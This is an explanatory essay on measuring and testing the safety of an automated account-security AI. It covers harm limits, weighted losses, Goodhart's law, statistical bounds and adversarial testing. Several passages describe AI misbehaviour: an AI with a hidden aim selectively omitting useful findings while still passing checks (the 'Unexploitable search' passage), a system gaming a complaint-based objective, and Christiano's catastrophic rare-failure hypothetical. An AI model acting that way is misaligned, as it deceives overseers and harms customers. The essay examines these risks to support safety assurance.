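*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) lists the conditions such bounds normally need. The loss must have a limited slope and be convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, so that small steps downhill lead to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have losses like that. Christiano acknowledged this and called his argument for extending the bounds to them heuristic. He reasoned that if training can't find the best settings, this limits a well-behaved system as much as the actual one, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training could find. He said he would change his mind if experiments contradicted his argument.

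The standard bound also compares the learner with a single fixed model. If thieves keep changing their methods, the best fixed model for a whole year may be mediocre in any given month, so a guarantee of doing nearly as well as that model is weak.

Feedback also has to arrive, even if late, as it does for every round in the 2026 paper. But the company may never learn that it let a thief into an account the owner had forgotten. If it locks an account and the person never returns, it may not find out whether that person was a thief or a customer who gave up.

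A good average can also hide poor behaviour in rare situations. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a simulated system that learned from human rewards over 20,000 rounds. Its overall shortfall dropped to about a fifteenth of the lowest that a simple fixed policy could reach. But each situation came up only about once in 144 rounds, or 139 times in total. The system did not beat the fixed policy in every situation, and where people never rewarded an action, it still took that action about 0.7% of the time. For the invented company, the rare situation might be a customer who can log in only from a shared library computer.

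A low average error rate is little reassurance if one error can be catastrophic. Christiano gave Filan the example of a system that works well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it sets out to kill everyone. At 2 million actions a day, the invented system would take more than a million years to make that many decisions. But a one-in-a-billion error, which might be erasing the customer database, would occur about every 500 days, and a test of 30,000 actions without a failure would provide almost no evidence against it.

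The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the system has a good objective. Christiano defined low stakes to set the other difficulties aside and work on this one. Suppose the company trains its system to minimise complaints. A customer who is locked out and gives up doesn't complain. The system may therefore learn to lock the accounts of people who rarely contact support, and retraining it every night would only make it learn this faster.

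Christiano warned that a world of low-stakes decisions could still go very wrong for a related reason. He imagined safeguards so strong that any large change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still gradually make the world worse if people understood none of the steps. In the interview he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose orders somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. The bound doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the harm that the objective measures.

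*Unexploitable search*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a system with a hidden aim could serve that aim when a task has several acceptable answers, by choosing among them. It might give sound advice on experiments but never mention anything the researchers had overlooked, and each answer would still pass its check. The institute proposes a training game that would push the system to vary its choices, but even under idealised assumptions the game guarantees only that at least half the outputs are good. Sorting decisions one type at a time cannot remove this danger, so the operator also has to look for patterns across many decisions.

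### Four questions for sorting decisions

Companies have long treated some kinds of automated decisions differently from others. *When we don't want to know* (Weinberger, 2016) describes how the credit-scoring company FICO gives its fraud-detecting neural network all the data it can, but deliberately withholds information when it calculates credit scores. A low credit score can affect a person for years, whereas a suspicious transaction may only lead to a phone call to the cardholder.

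An operator can sort its own decisions by asking four questions about each type of action.

The operator should judge how much harm one wrong decision could do by the worst plausible case, since a typical error may be trivial. If a single error would be unacceptable, the action is not low-stakes, however accurate the system is.

**Can the operator reverse the harm as well as the action?** Unlocking an account takes a second, but it doesn't get the customer the flight they failed to book while the account was locked.

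**How many decisions can go wrong before the operator stops them?** Buhl and colleagues ask for the smallest number of bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome, cautiously assuming that every error is as harmful as it could be. Suppose the company considers 5,000 wrongful lockouts from one fault unacceptable. If it limits locks to 10,000 a day, spread evenly at about 420 an hour, it has roughly 12 hours to notice a fault and stop it.

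If the operator will never learn whether the system's decisions were right, retraining can't correct the errors, and any error rate based on complaints will be too low. People will have to investigate a sample of cases or make the decisions themselves.

The answers shouldn't be combined into a single score, because a good answer to one question may not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, mistakenly deleting an account is no easier to reverse if it rarely happens. The table applies the questions to five actions of the invented system.

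| Action | Harm from one error | Reversible? | Errors before correction | Does the truth emerge? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a password-reset link to the email address on file | A puzzling message | Yes, the link expires | Many, but minor | Usually within days | Unexamined |
| Lock an account | Loss of access for hours or days | The lock is, missed payments may not be | At most 420 an hour | Mostly, through complaints | Unexamined, with an hourly limit and a quick appeal |
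| Approve a change of postal address | A bank card or goods go to a thief | Yes, until something ships | Possibly weeks' worth | Often late | Unexamined, but nothing ships for seven days |
| Replace both the email address and the phone number on an account | A thief takes over the account | With difficulty | Few at first, until thieves repeat what works | Late or never | A person decides |
| Permanently delete an account | The owner loses everything in it | No | One is too many | Too late to help | Blocked |

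The limit on locks would have halved the damage from the fault described earlier, which locked out about 830 people in an hour. But in a real wave of thefts, the system would reach the limit and leave some stolen accounts open. Above the limit, the company could ask for a second proof of identity instead of locking the account.

The seven-day delay gives the real owner time to object to an address change they didn't request, if the company also writes to the old address and to the email on file. The company can then discover an error sooner and reverse it more easily. Customers who have really moved will have to wait a week for a new card.

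A request to replace both contact details at once must go to a person, because approving it wrongly can lock out the real owner and remove the means of proving their identity, leaving them no easy way to appeal. If customers make 2,000 such requests a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would keep about 42 people busy on eight-hour shifts, compared with the 2,080 needed to read everything. The reviews need that much time because hurried approval can provide little protection, as it did when the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them. In ten minutes an employee can phone the old number and learn something that isn't in the system's data, but a 30-second look at the same data may add nothing.

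The company should not give the system permission to delete accounts. The system could still deactivate an account, which is reversible, and an employee could approve the permanent deletion 30 days later. The company loses very little by waiting, because nobody needs an account deleted within milliseconds.

The law can override this sorting. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Rudin quotes, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Whether the article covers a lockout may depend on what the account is for, since losing access to wages is more significant than losing access to a shopping history. The company should also repeat the sorting whenever it adds a service, because every existing action on an account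 becomes more dangerous if the account begins to hold money.

The company must also sort sequences of actions. A thief who can't replace the email address and the phone number together may ask for one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and each request would look minor by itself. The company could close this gap by treating any two changes to contact details within 30 days as a single replacement and sending the second to a person.

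## Choosing what to measure and setting limits

After the invented company decides which actions its system may take without anyone reading them, it must still say how much harm from those actions it will accept. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) ask how good a system has to be, which is one of their four key questions. They draw on the engineering of aircraft controls and similar systems, where engineers list the ways a system could cause harm before writing its requirements.

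### A limit for each harm

The company's list needs to include the harm of doing too little, such as leaving a stolen account open. Otherwise the company could meet every limit by switching the system off. The limits below are invented, and the rates are shares of all 2 million daily actions.

| Harm | Limit per action | Limit per day | Response above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded password-reset message | 1 in 200 | 10,000 | Engineers correct it in the next release |
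| Wrongful lockout | 1.5 in 10,000 | 300 | The system asks for a second proof of identity instead of locking |
| Stolen account left open | 1 in 20,000 | 100 | The system asks for a second proof in more cases |
| Account handed to a thief | 1 in 500,000 | 4 | The company pauses all changes of contact details |
| Account deleted by mistake | None allowed | 0 | The company stops the system |

At the invented system's volume, an accuracy of 99.99% means 200 wrongful lockouts a day. If the volume doubled at the same accuracy, the system would wrongly lock out 400 people a day, and a limit on the error rate alone would not catch the increase. A limit on the daily count alone can miss a higher error rate when volume falls. On a public holiday with only 500,000 actions, 200 wrongful lockouts would be within the limit of 300, though the system would be making errors at four times its usual rate.

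The daily limit should be based on what customers and staff can cope with. If the support team can restore 300 accounts a day, the 301st customer has to wait until the next day, so a lockout that would have lasted an hour lasts a day.

Limits also have to leave room for chance. If errors occur independently, a system that averages 200 a day will usually produce between about 170 and 230. An alarm at 210 would go off nearly one day in four with nothing wrong, and staff would soon ignore it. An alarm at 250 would go off by chance less than once in five years. The company could therefore investigate at 250 and act at 300. (Since it can only estimate the true count, it would need wider margins in practice.)

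The company should write down its responses before it needs them, because a team dealing with a problem can always find a reason to wait for more data. For example, *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, lets payment firms skip an extra identity check on online payments that their own analysis rates as low-risk, provided their fraud rate stays under a limit. The rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments over 90 days, and firms must count each fraud in full even if they later recover the money. For payments of up to €250, the limit is €6 in every €10,000, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority.

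A firm that exceeds its limit must tell the regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two quarters in a row above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can resume only after a full quarter at or below the limit, and must first show the regulator evidence of this. Nobody at the firm has to judge whether an excess is serious enough to act on. Two quarters would be far too long to wait at the invented company, however, since a fault there could lock out 420 people an hour.

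### Weighing grave errors against small ones

Separate limits on each kind of error don't settle which of two versions of a system is better when one makes more errors of one kind and fewer of another. To compare them, the company can give each kind of error a weight based on its harm, multiply each weight by the number of errors of that kind, and add up the results. Suppose it gives an unneeded reset message a weight of 1, a wrongful lockout 50, and an account handed to a thief 2,000. One account handed to a thief then counts as much as 2,000 unneeded messages.

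| | Weight | Current version, per day | New version, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded reset messages | 1 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful lockouts | 50 | 200 | 180 |
| Accounts handed to thieves | 2,000 | 2 | 5 |
| Total errors | | 6,202 | 5,185 |
| Weighted loss | | 20,000 | 24,000 |

The new version makes 16% fewer errors but does 20% more harm, assuming both versions leave the same number of stolen accounts open. A difference between two and five in one day could easily be chance, but a difference between 60 and 150 over a month could not.

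The weights are judgements, and people will disagree about them, but they may not have to agree on exact numbers. Here the new version is worse if handing over one account is at least as bad as sending about 670 unneeded messages, and better otherwise. Someone who would choose a weight of 1,000 and someone who would choose 5,000 can therefore both reject the new version.

Other industries already use weights. The payment rules weight fraud by money, so one fraud of €250 counts as much as 25 frauds of €10. Railways combine deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries into a single figure, called fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI). According to *Missing the mark*, by the rail consultancy Acmena, FWI is more reliable for established technologies, which have ample accident data. A new AI system has little data about its most serious errors, so a weighted total will be least certain for the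 errors that carry the largest weights.

A weighted total also lets a company offset serious harm with enough small improvements. If the new version had sent no unneeded messages, its loss would have been 19,000, and it would have scored better than the current version despite handing over more than twice as many accounts. The separate limit of four such accounts a day prevents this. Mistaken deletion has no weight in the total because no improvement elsewhere should make it acceptable.

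### What to compare the system with

The previous process is the most natural baseline. If customers suffer less harm than they did under it, going back would hurt them. But the comparison depends on volume. Suppose clerks handled 200,000 actions a day and wrongly locked out 4 customers per 10,000 actions, or 80 a day. The AI system's error rate is a quarter of that, but it locks out 200 customers a day because it handles ten times as many actions. Whether customers are better off depends on what used to happen to the other 1.8 million requests. If people waited a week for a password reset, the old process did a lot of harm that nobody recorded as an error.

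People may also expect more from a machine than from the people it replaces. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, a target at least as strict as the standard for commercial aircraft. US driving has a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so a target of one death per billion miles would be roughly a tenfold improvement. They quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who called a ten-to-one improvement "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess thought even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

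One fault in an automated system can harm many people at once, which is some reason for a stricter standard. But on Diess's own figures, holding back a system that is ten times safer would lead to up to 2,880 avoidable deaths a year. A manufacturer has to plan for the public's likely reaction, but that reaction doesn't show that the stricter target does less harm.

A careful human is a better standard than the old process if the old process was bad. The company could give the same 1,000 cases to the system and to experienced employees, who would have ten minutes per case, and compare the results. This would show how many of the system's errors were avoidable with the information it had. It would be unfair to treat this as a comparison with what the company could otherwise provide, because spending ten minutes on every action would take tens of thousands of employees. Experienced employees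 also disagree with each other, and they may be worse than a model at spotting patterns across thousands of logins.

A limit of zero makes sense when the company can meet it by removing a permission, as it did with deletion. But the only way to guarantee zero wrongful lockouts is never to lock an account, which would leave every stolen account open.

For lockouts, the previous process should be the minimum standard and the careful human should be the target. Between the two, the company could borrow a British principle that Bloomfield and Rushby mention, under which an operator keeps reducing a tolerable risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A system that met its limit last year might then fail this year if a cheap improvement had become available and the company hadn't made it.

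### Averages that hide a group

Suppose 1% of customers use screen readers, software that reads pages aloud to blind people, and their error rate is ten times that of other customers because the system mistakes their unusual way of moving through a page for an attack. If the rate for other customers is r, the overall rate is 0.99r + 0.01 × 10r = 1.09r, which is only 9% higher than r.

In the invented company, this group would account for about 20,000 actions a day and have 20 wrongful lockouts instead of two. The total would rise from 200 to 218, which is within ordinary daily variation and below the alarm at 250, but anyone who counted the group separately would notice the increase immediately.

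The company therefore also needs a limit for groups, for example that no group's error rate may exceed three times the overall rate. It could start with groups for which there is an obvious reason to expect more errors, such as people who use assistive software, old phones, shared computers or less common languages. The company may not know who belongs to some groups, because it has no record of disability or ethnicity and may have good reasons not to collect that information.

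Small groups also need their own samples. A random sample of 30,000 actions would include about 300 from screen-reader users, and it would probably contain none of their wrongful lockouts, even if their error rate were ten times the usual one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, describes a daily sample that concentrates on widely seen and high-risk content, corrects for this in the estimate, and lets staff break the results down on a dashboard. But if the company breaks results down into 200 groups and tests each with 95% confidence, about ten will appear to have a problem by chance, so it should treat a first alarm as a reason to collect more data.

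Averages over time can hide harm in the same way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that the rate of mistakes on Facebook and Instagram was consistent in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. A one-day doubling would raise a quarter's total by only about 1%.

### Outcomes, stand-ins and early warnings

An outcome measure counts the harm itself. The best-known published examples come from social media. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argued that hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech seen 10 times in 30 minutes, so the company chose to count how often people see such content. Meta's *Prevalence* explains the calculation:

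1. Meta records a view each time a post appears on someone's screen.
2. It draws a sample of views, taking more from places where violations are more likely, for some types of violation.
3. Reviewers read each sampled post in full and label it as violating the rules or not. Sometimes two people review a post, and a third decides if they disagree.
4. Meta estimates the share of all views that were of violating posts and publishes a range with 95% confidence. For very rare violations it publishes only an upper limit.

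According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or seven to eight views in every 10,000.

The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to views. This assumption is reasonable for nudity but poor for a threat, which may do all its harm when one person reads it. The measure also excludes private conversations. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, excludes spam and live broadcasts, and its published range doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

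Both measures also change when the rules or the reviewers change. YouTube tightened its rules on gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says that this slightly raised the rate. On Instagram, the measured share of views that were of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for the people who label samples. A company that sets a limit should therefore specify how it will measure, and when it changes methods, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a while.

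A stand-in measure counts something that is easier to observe than the harm and usually moves with it. For the invented company, this might be upheld appeals, which arrive daily and cost nothing extra to count, but leave out everyone who gives up. Facebook (2021) used to emphasise its proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that its own systems found before any user reported it. The rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing", because a post that nobody finds is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Counts of activity are even weaker measures. YouTube removed 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*, but that number would rise if detection improved or if people uploaded more bad videos.

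Early-warning measures change before harm occurs, or while it is still small. The best-developed is the safety performance indicator, which comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. An ordinary performance indicator can track anything a business cares about, but *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that a safety performance indicator has a threshold and belongs to a specific claim in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe. If the indicator crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

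Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a car will not hit pedestrians, supported by a lesser claim that it will stay at least one metre away from them. The car can break the lesser claim many times without hurting anyone, and engineers learn something each time. If a single car gets too close too often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

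The invented company might claim in its safety case that no single fault will lock out more than 5,000 customers. It could support this with the claim that no single reason ever accounts for more than a fifth of the locks in an hour. If a phone maker released an update that made the system treat every new phone as suspicious, the share of locks for that reason could exceed a fifth within the hour, while most appeals would arrive the next day.

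Crossing a threshold disproves a claim at once, but under current practice, months without a crossing count in its favour only when experts review the case. There is good reason for this caution. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated good experience can increase people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Their paper offers a framework rather than new measurements. An indicator that stays within its threshold may also be a bad indicator. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators themselves perform as expected. If wrongful lockouts doubled without triggering any early warning, the company would need new early warnings as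 well as a repair.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target. Suppose the invented company pays its engineers a bonus when upheld appeals fall. The engineers could earn it by improving the system or by moving the appeal form to a page that few customers find. An AI system can do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewards the measure instead of the underlying goal. Kasneci and Kasneci note that this problem gets worse when a model can act on its environment.

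Meta's recent effort to reduce mistaken removals improved one measure while another got worse. In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech on its platforms. By the second quarter, it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Views of violent and graphic content on Facebook increased that quarter, which Meta attributed to changes it had made.

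A platform can always reduce mistaken removals by removing less. If it removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them might be harmless. If it removes only the 50,000 clearest cases, perhaps 1,000 will be harmless. Its mistakes fall by 90%, and its precision, the share of removals that are correct, rises from 90% to 98%, but 41,000 more posts that break the rules stay up. Social Media Today made this objection to Meta's figures, arguing that fewer mistakes partly reflected weaker enforcement and that the summary was misleading.

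The evidence doesn't establish that anyone at Meta gamed a measure. Meta had said openly that it wanted to remove less, and the share of views that went to violating content stayed about the same in most categories. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed another increase in violent content that quarter largely to changes in how reviewers label samples. Outsiders could see the possible trade-off only because Meta published a measure of violating content that stayed up alongside its figures on mistakes.

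Pairing measures in this way is the simplest protection. The invented company should never reward a fall in wrongful lockouts without also checking how many stolen accounts the system left open. It could also hold a measure back, keeping the results from engineers and out of training. For example, employees outside the engineering team could phone 50 randomly chosen people each week who had been locked out and never appealed. If upheld appeals fell but the callers kept finding just as many genuine customers, the appeal process would have got worse while the system stayed the same. If the company uses a held-back measure to approve every release, however, engineers will gradually learn what passes, so the company needs to replace the measure from time to time.

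Someone other than the builder should control at least one measure. Under the EU payment rules, auditors check each firm's fraud rate, and regulators can demand the method used to calculate it. Google asked an outside expert to review how YouTube samples views, and Analysis Group published the report. This offers weaker protection because Google chose the reviewer and the question.

Control is harder to separate when AI both removes posts and measures what remains. Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun to use AI to help measure content that breaks its rules, and later credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook. If the model that removes posts and the model that labels the sample missed the same kinds of posts, those posts would stay up and not be counted as violations. Pinterest checks its labelling model against a "gold set", a collection of examples with trusted labels.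 The invented company could do the same, as long as people label the set and the engineers who build the lockout system never see it.

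## Testing before and during release

The invented company allows at most 1.5 wrongful lockouts in every 10,000 actions. Before a new version of its system acts on real accounts, the company needs evidence that the version will stay within that limit. It can run the version on many cases, have people check the results and count the serious errors. If they find none, the company can calculate a 95% upper bound on the error rate from the number of cases checked.

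### The rule of three

Suppose the system makes a serious error on each decision with probability p, independently of its other decisions. It gets one decision right with probability 1 − p, and n decisions in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run of n decisions would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

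| Decisions checked, no serious error | 95% upper bound | Checking time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 50 minutes |
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 | About 4 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 250 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one employee |

The system could process 3 million cases in a day and a half at its usual pace, but large tests are still expensive because people have to check the answers.

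A company that required a test with no serious errors would also reject most good versions. It would need 20,000 decisions without a serious error to show that the rate is below 1.5 in 10,000. A version that makes one serious error in 10,000 is within that limit, but it would make two on average in a test of that size, and would get through without any only about one time in seven. The company should therefore run a larger test and allow some errors. After n decisions, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n with no errors, 4.7/n with one and 29/n with 20. If testers find 20 errors in 200,000 decisions, the upper bound is just under the limit. A version with the current error rate would pass that test a little more than half the time, and would pass a test of 400,000 decisions almost nine times in ten.

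### What can go wrong with the calculation

The formula treats test cases as independent. Suppose the 30,000 cases come from only 300 customers, with 100 actions each, and the system's errors depend on something about the customer, such as an unusual phone. The company has in effect tested only 300 cases, and the bound is 1 in 100.

Test cases also have to be statistically representative of what the software will meet in operation, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) insist in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They point out that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A company can easily use unrepresentative cases without noticing. For example, a test built from old cases in which staff agreed on the right answer leaves out the ambiguous ones. If those make up 2% of all cases and the system gets one in 200 of them wrong, the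 test will miss errors that occur in 1 in 10,000 cases overall.

The system must stay the same throughout the test. Suppose testers find an error after 20,000 cases, engineers fix it, and the next 10,000 cases are clean. Strictly, only the last 10,000 cases count, so the bound on the error rate is 3 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. The warning applies strongly to AI, because retraining a model to correct one kind of case can change its behaviour on any other.

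Finally, the checkers have to recognise errors. If they miss one in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If they miss all errors of a certain kind, the test provides no evidence about that kind.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft control engineers reached the limits of testing long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure. Even then, one failure would not be enough for a good estimate of the failure rate.

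Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether engineers could reach the target reliability sooner by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, six bug fixes had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows. Engineers find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In the command-and-control system they analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

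The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made a similar argument about self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers have about 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive close to 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 14 years to cover that distance. Showing that they were 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 1,400 years.

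Not all of these arguments apply to a system that makes account decisions. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the aircraft standard in 1.3 years instead of a million years. They add that testers must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

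How much the invented company can test therefore depends on who or what can recognise the error. A simple program can detect an attempt to delete an account, so the company could run hundreds of millions of simulated cases and search the logs. No simple program can recognise a wrongful lockout; if one could, the company would use it instead of the AI system. The 200,000 to 400,000 checks needed for lockouts are a large but feasible job. Showing that the system hands fewer than 1 account in 500,000 to a thief would take 1.5 million decisions without such an error. Checking them may take ten minutes each, or 250,000 hours in total.

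### Reaching beyond the size of the test

The classic arguments assume that testers know nothing about a system except its test results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that test results alone support only weak conclusions. If a system has run for n hours without failing, the best estimate of the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. Regulators can still approve aircraft, which have a good safety record, because engineers also have evidence about how the software works and how carefully people designed and checked it.

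Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with tests. Suppose engineers are 95% confident, before any testing, that a system contains no fault that could cause a certain failure. They then run it n times without seeing that failure. In case there is a fault after all, they assume the worst about how often it causes the failure. The worst case is an intermediate rate, because a fault that often causes the failure would probably have done so during the test, and one that hardly ever causes it is unlikely to do harm soon.

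We can work this out. Let x be the chance that an existing fault would stay hidden through n runs. The chance that it is there and causes a failure in the next r × n runs is then

0.05 × x × (1 − x^r) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

Trying every x between 0 and 1 gives an upper limit on the chance of failure. That chance is at most about 1.3% over another n runs, compared with 50% when only the test results count, and at most about 3.6% over another 10n runs. Bloomfield and Rushby state the result as a rule of thumb that after n hours without failure, another 10n failure-free hours are likely.

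Most of the reassurance comes from the engineers' initial confidence. Even without tests, the chance of failure could not exceed 5%, because they started out 95% sure there was no fault. If that confidence was misplaced, the calculation is worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore doubt that the method suits AI systems. Engineers normally justify such confidence by understanding nearly everything a critical component does, and nobody understands a large neural network that well.

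For the invented company, the method is useless for wrongful lockouts, since everyone knows the system makes some. It works better for deletions, because the company uses a few lines of ordinary code to reject any deletion command, and an engineer can read those lines and have good reason to be confident in them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this general approach of trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can check by conventional means.

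"Bootstrapping" reduces the amount of testing required before release. A new aircraft type doesn't need evidence for its whole service life on its first day. With a tenfold multiplier, engineers need 10,000 hours of testing to have confidence in the first 100,000 hours of flight. Once the first aircraft have flown those 100,000 hours safely, that record justifies confidence in a longer period with more aircraft.

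Recent research tries to forecast rare failures from test results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will respond harmfully to each test query. This probability can be very small but above zero for a query that the model handled correctly every time testers tried it. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows, so a developer can measure the trend in a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected in live use. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

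At that ratio, the invented company could use 2,000 cases to forecast the worst of a day's 2 million. That is much better than the rule of three, which would only bound the failure rate at 3 in 2,000. But the forecast assumes that live cases come from the same source as the test cases and that the trend continues. It would miss a failure with its own trigger, such as a date format that none of the 2,000 cases contain. A line through a few points can also be extended much further than anyone can check, as in Butler and Finelli's projection of 23 bug fixes.

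### Trying to make the system fail

Random cases are good for estimating an error rate but inefficient for finding faults, because most of them are easy. Robust testing looks for faults deliberately. Testers have to choose where to look because they can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook attributes this partly to unpredictable outputs that small changes in the input can alter, which also make it harder to generalise from any particular test.

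Testers can use that sensitivity to small changes to find errors. They take a real login by a genuine customer, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the browser version or an accent in the customer's name, and see whether the decision changes. If the system locks the account in one case and not the other, at least one decision is wrong, and the testers don't need to work out which to know this. A program can make these comparisons, so the company can run millions of them without a person checking each one. The method misses cases where the system makes the same mistake both times.

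Because outputs can vary, repeating a case exactly can also reveal faults. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measured both kinds of inconsistency. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A family stayed in the benchmark only if at least three out of four people answered the original correctly.

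Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. This score heavily penalizes occasional mistakes. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its single-try score on that question is 83%, but its chance of four correct answers in four tries is one in three, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those six answers avoid the mistake.

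The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. This stricter score also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on the stricter score.

If the top five models had made their mistakes independently, with the same chance of error on every attempt, they would have completed 16 attempts without a mistake only about 60% of the time. They did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Testers can't distinguish the two by running each test case once. Consistent mistakes are easier to investigate because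 engineers can reproduce them at will.

The clusters of mistakes were surprisingly small. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of four questions, it usually erred on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Passing one version of a case is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass close variants. Different models also tended to fail the same question, and in one family, 15 of the 18 models did. This makes it less likely that one model will catch another's mistakes.

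The 86% doesn't measure reliability in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had got wrong, and the models had no tools to check their answers. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, whereas an account-security system mostly handles tables and text. Comparing the two scores is still useful for any system that will face similar cases repeatedly. If the invented system handles a certain kind of login correctly five times in six, a customer who logs in that way every morning will probably be locked out within a week.

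Testers should also build cases that are rare in real traffic but very important. For example, a random sample contains few actions by customers who use screen readers, so the company could build or collect 1,000 such cases. If it found no serious errors in them, it could say with 95% confidence that the system wrongly locks out these customers in fewer than 3 actions per 1,000. That still allows up to 60 wrongful lockouts among their 20,000 actions a day, so the test mainly rules out gross faults. Testers must not add these cases to the random sample and apply the rule of three to the total, because the mixture doesn't resemble real traffic.

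In adversarial testing, people try to defeat the system as a real attacker would. The company might pay a team to take over test accounts, using the sort of stolen passwords and personal details that thieves buy. The test measures how much effort an attack takes, which can't be converted into an error rate. If the team succeeds on its four-hundredth attempt, the system has withstood 99.75% of attempts, but a thief who learns the method will use it every time, and the next 400 attempts might all succeed. The company should fix the weakness, then have a different team try again, since the first team already knows what it has tried.

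### Why live behaviour can differ

As the VentureBeat surveys showed, an AI feature can pass its tests and still fail when customers use it. Careless testing probably explains some of these failures, but careful tests can also mislead. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study for the Air Force, calls it "a certainty" that AI models in operation will meet conditions absent from their training. They will also meet conditions absent from their tests, such as when a company releases a new phone or a bank merger changes customers' details overnight.

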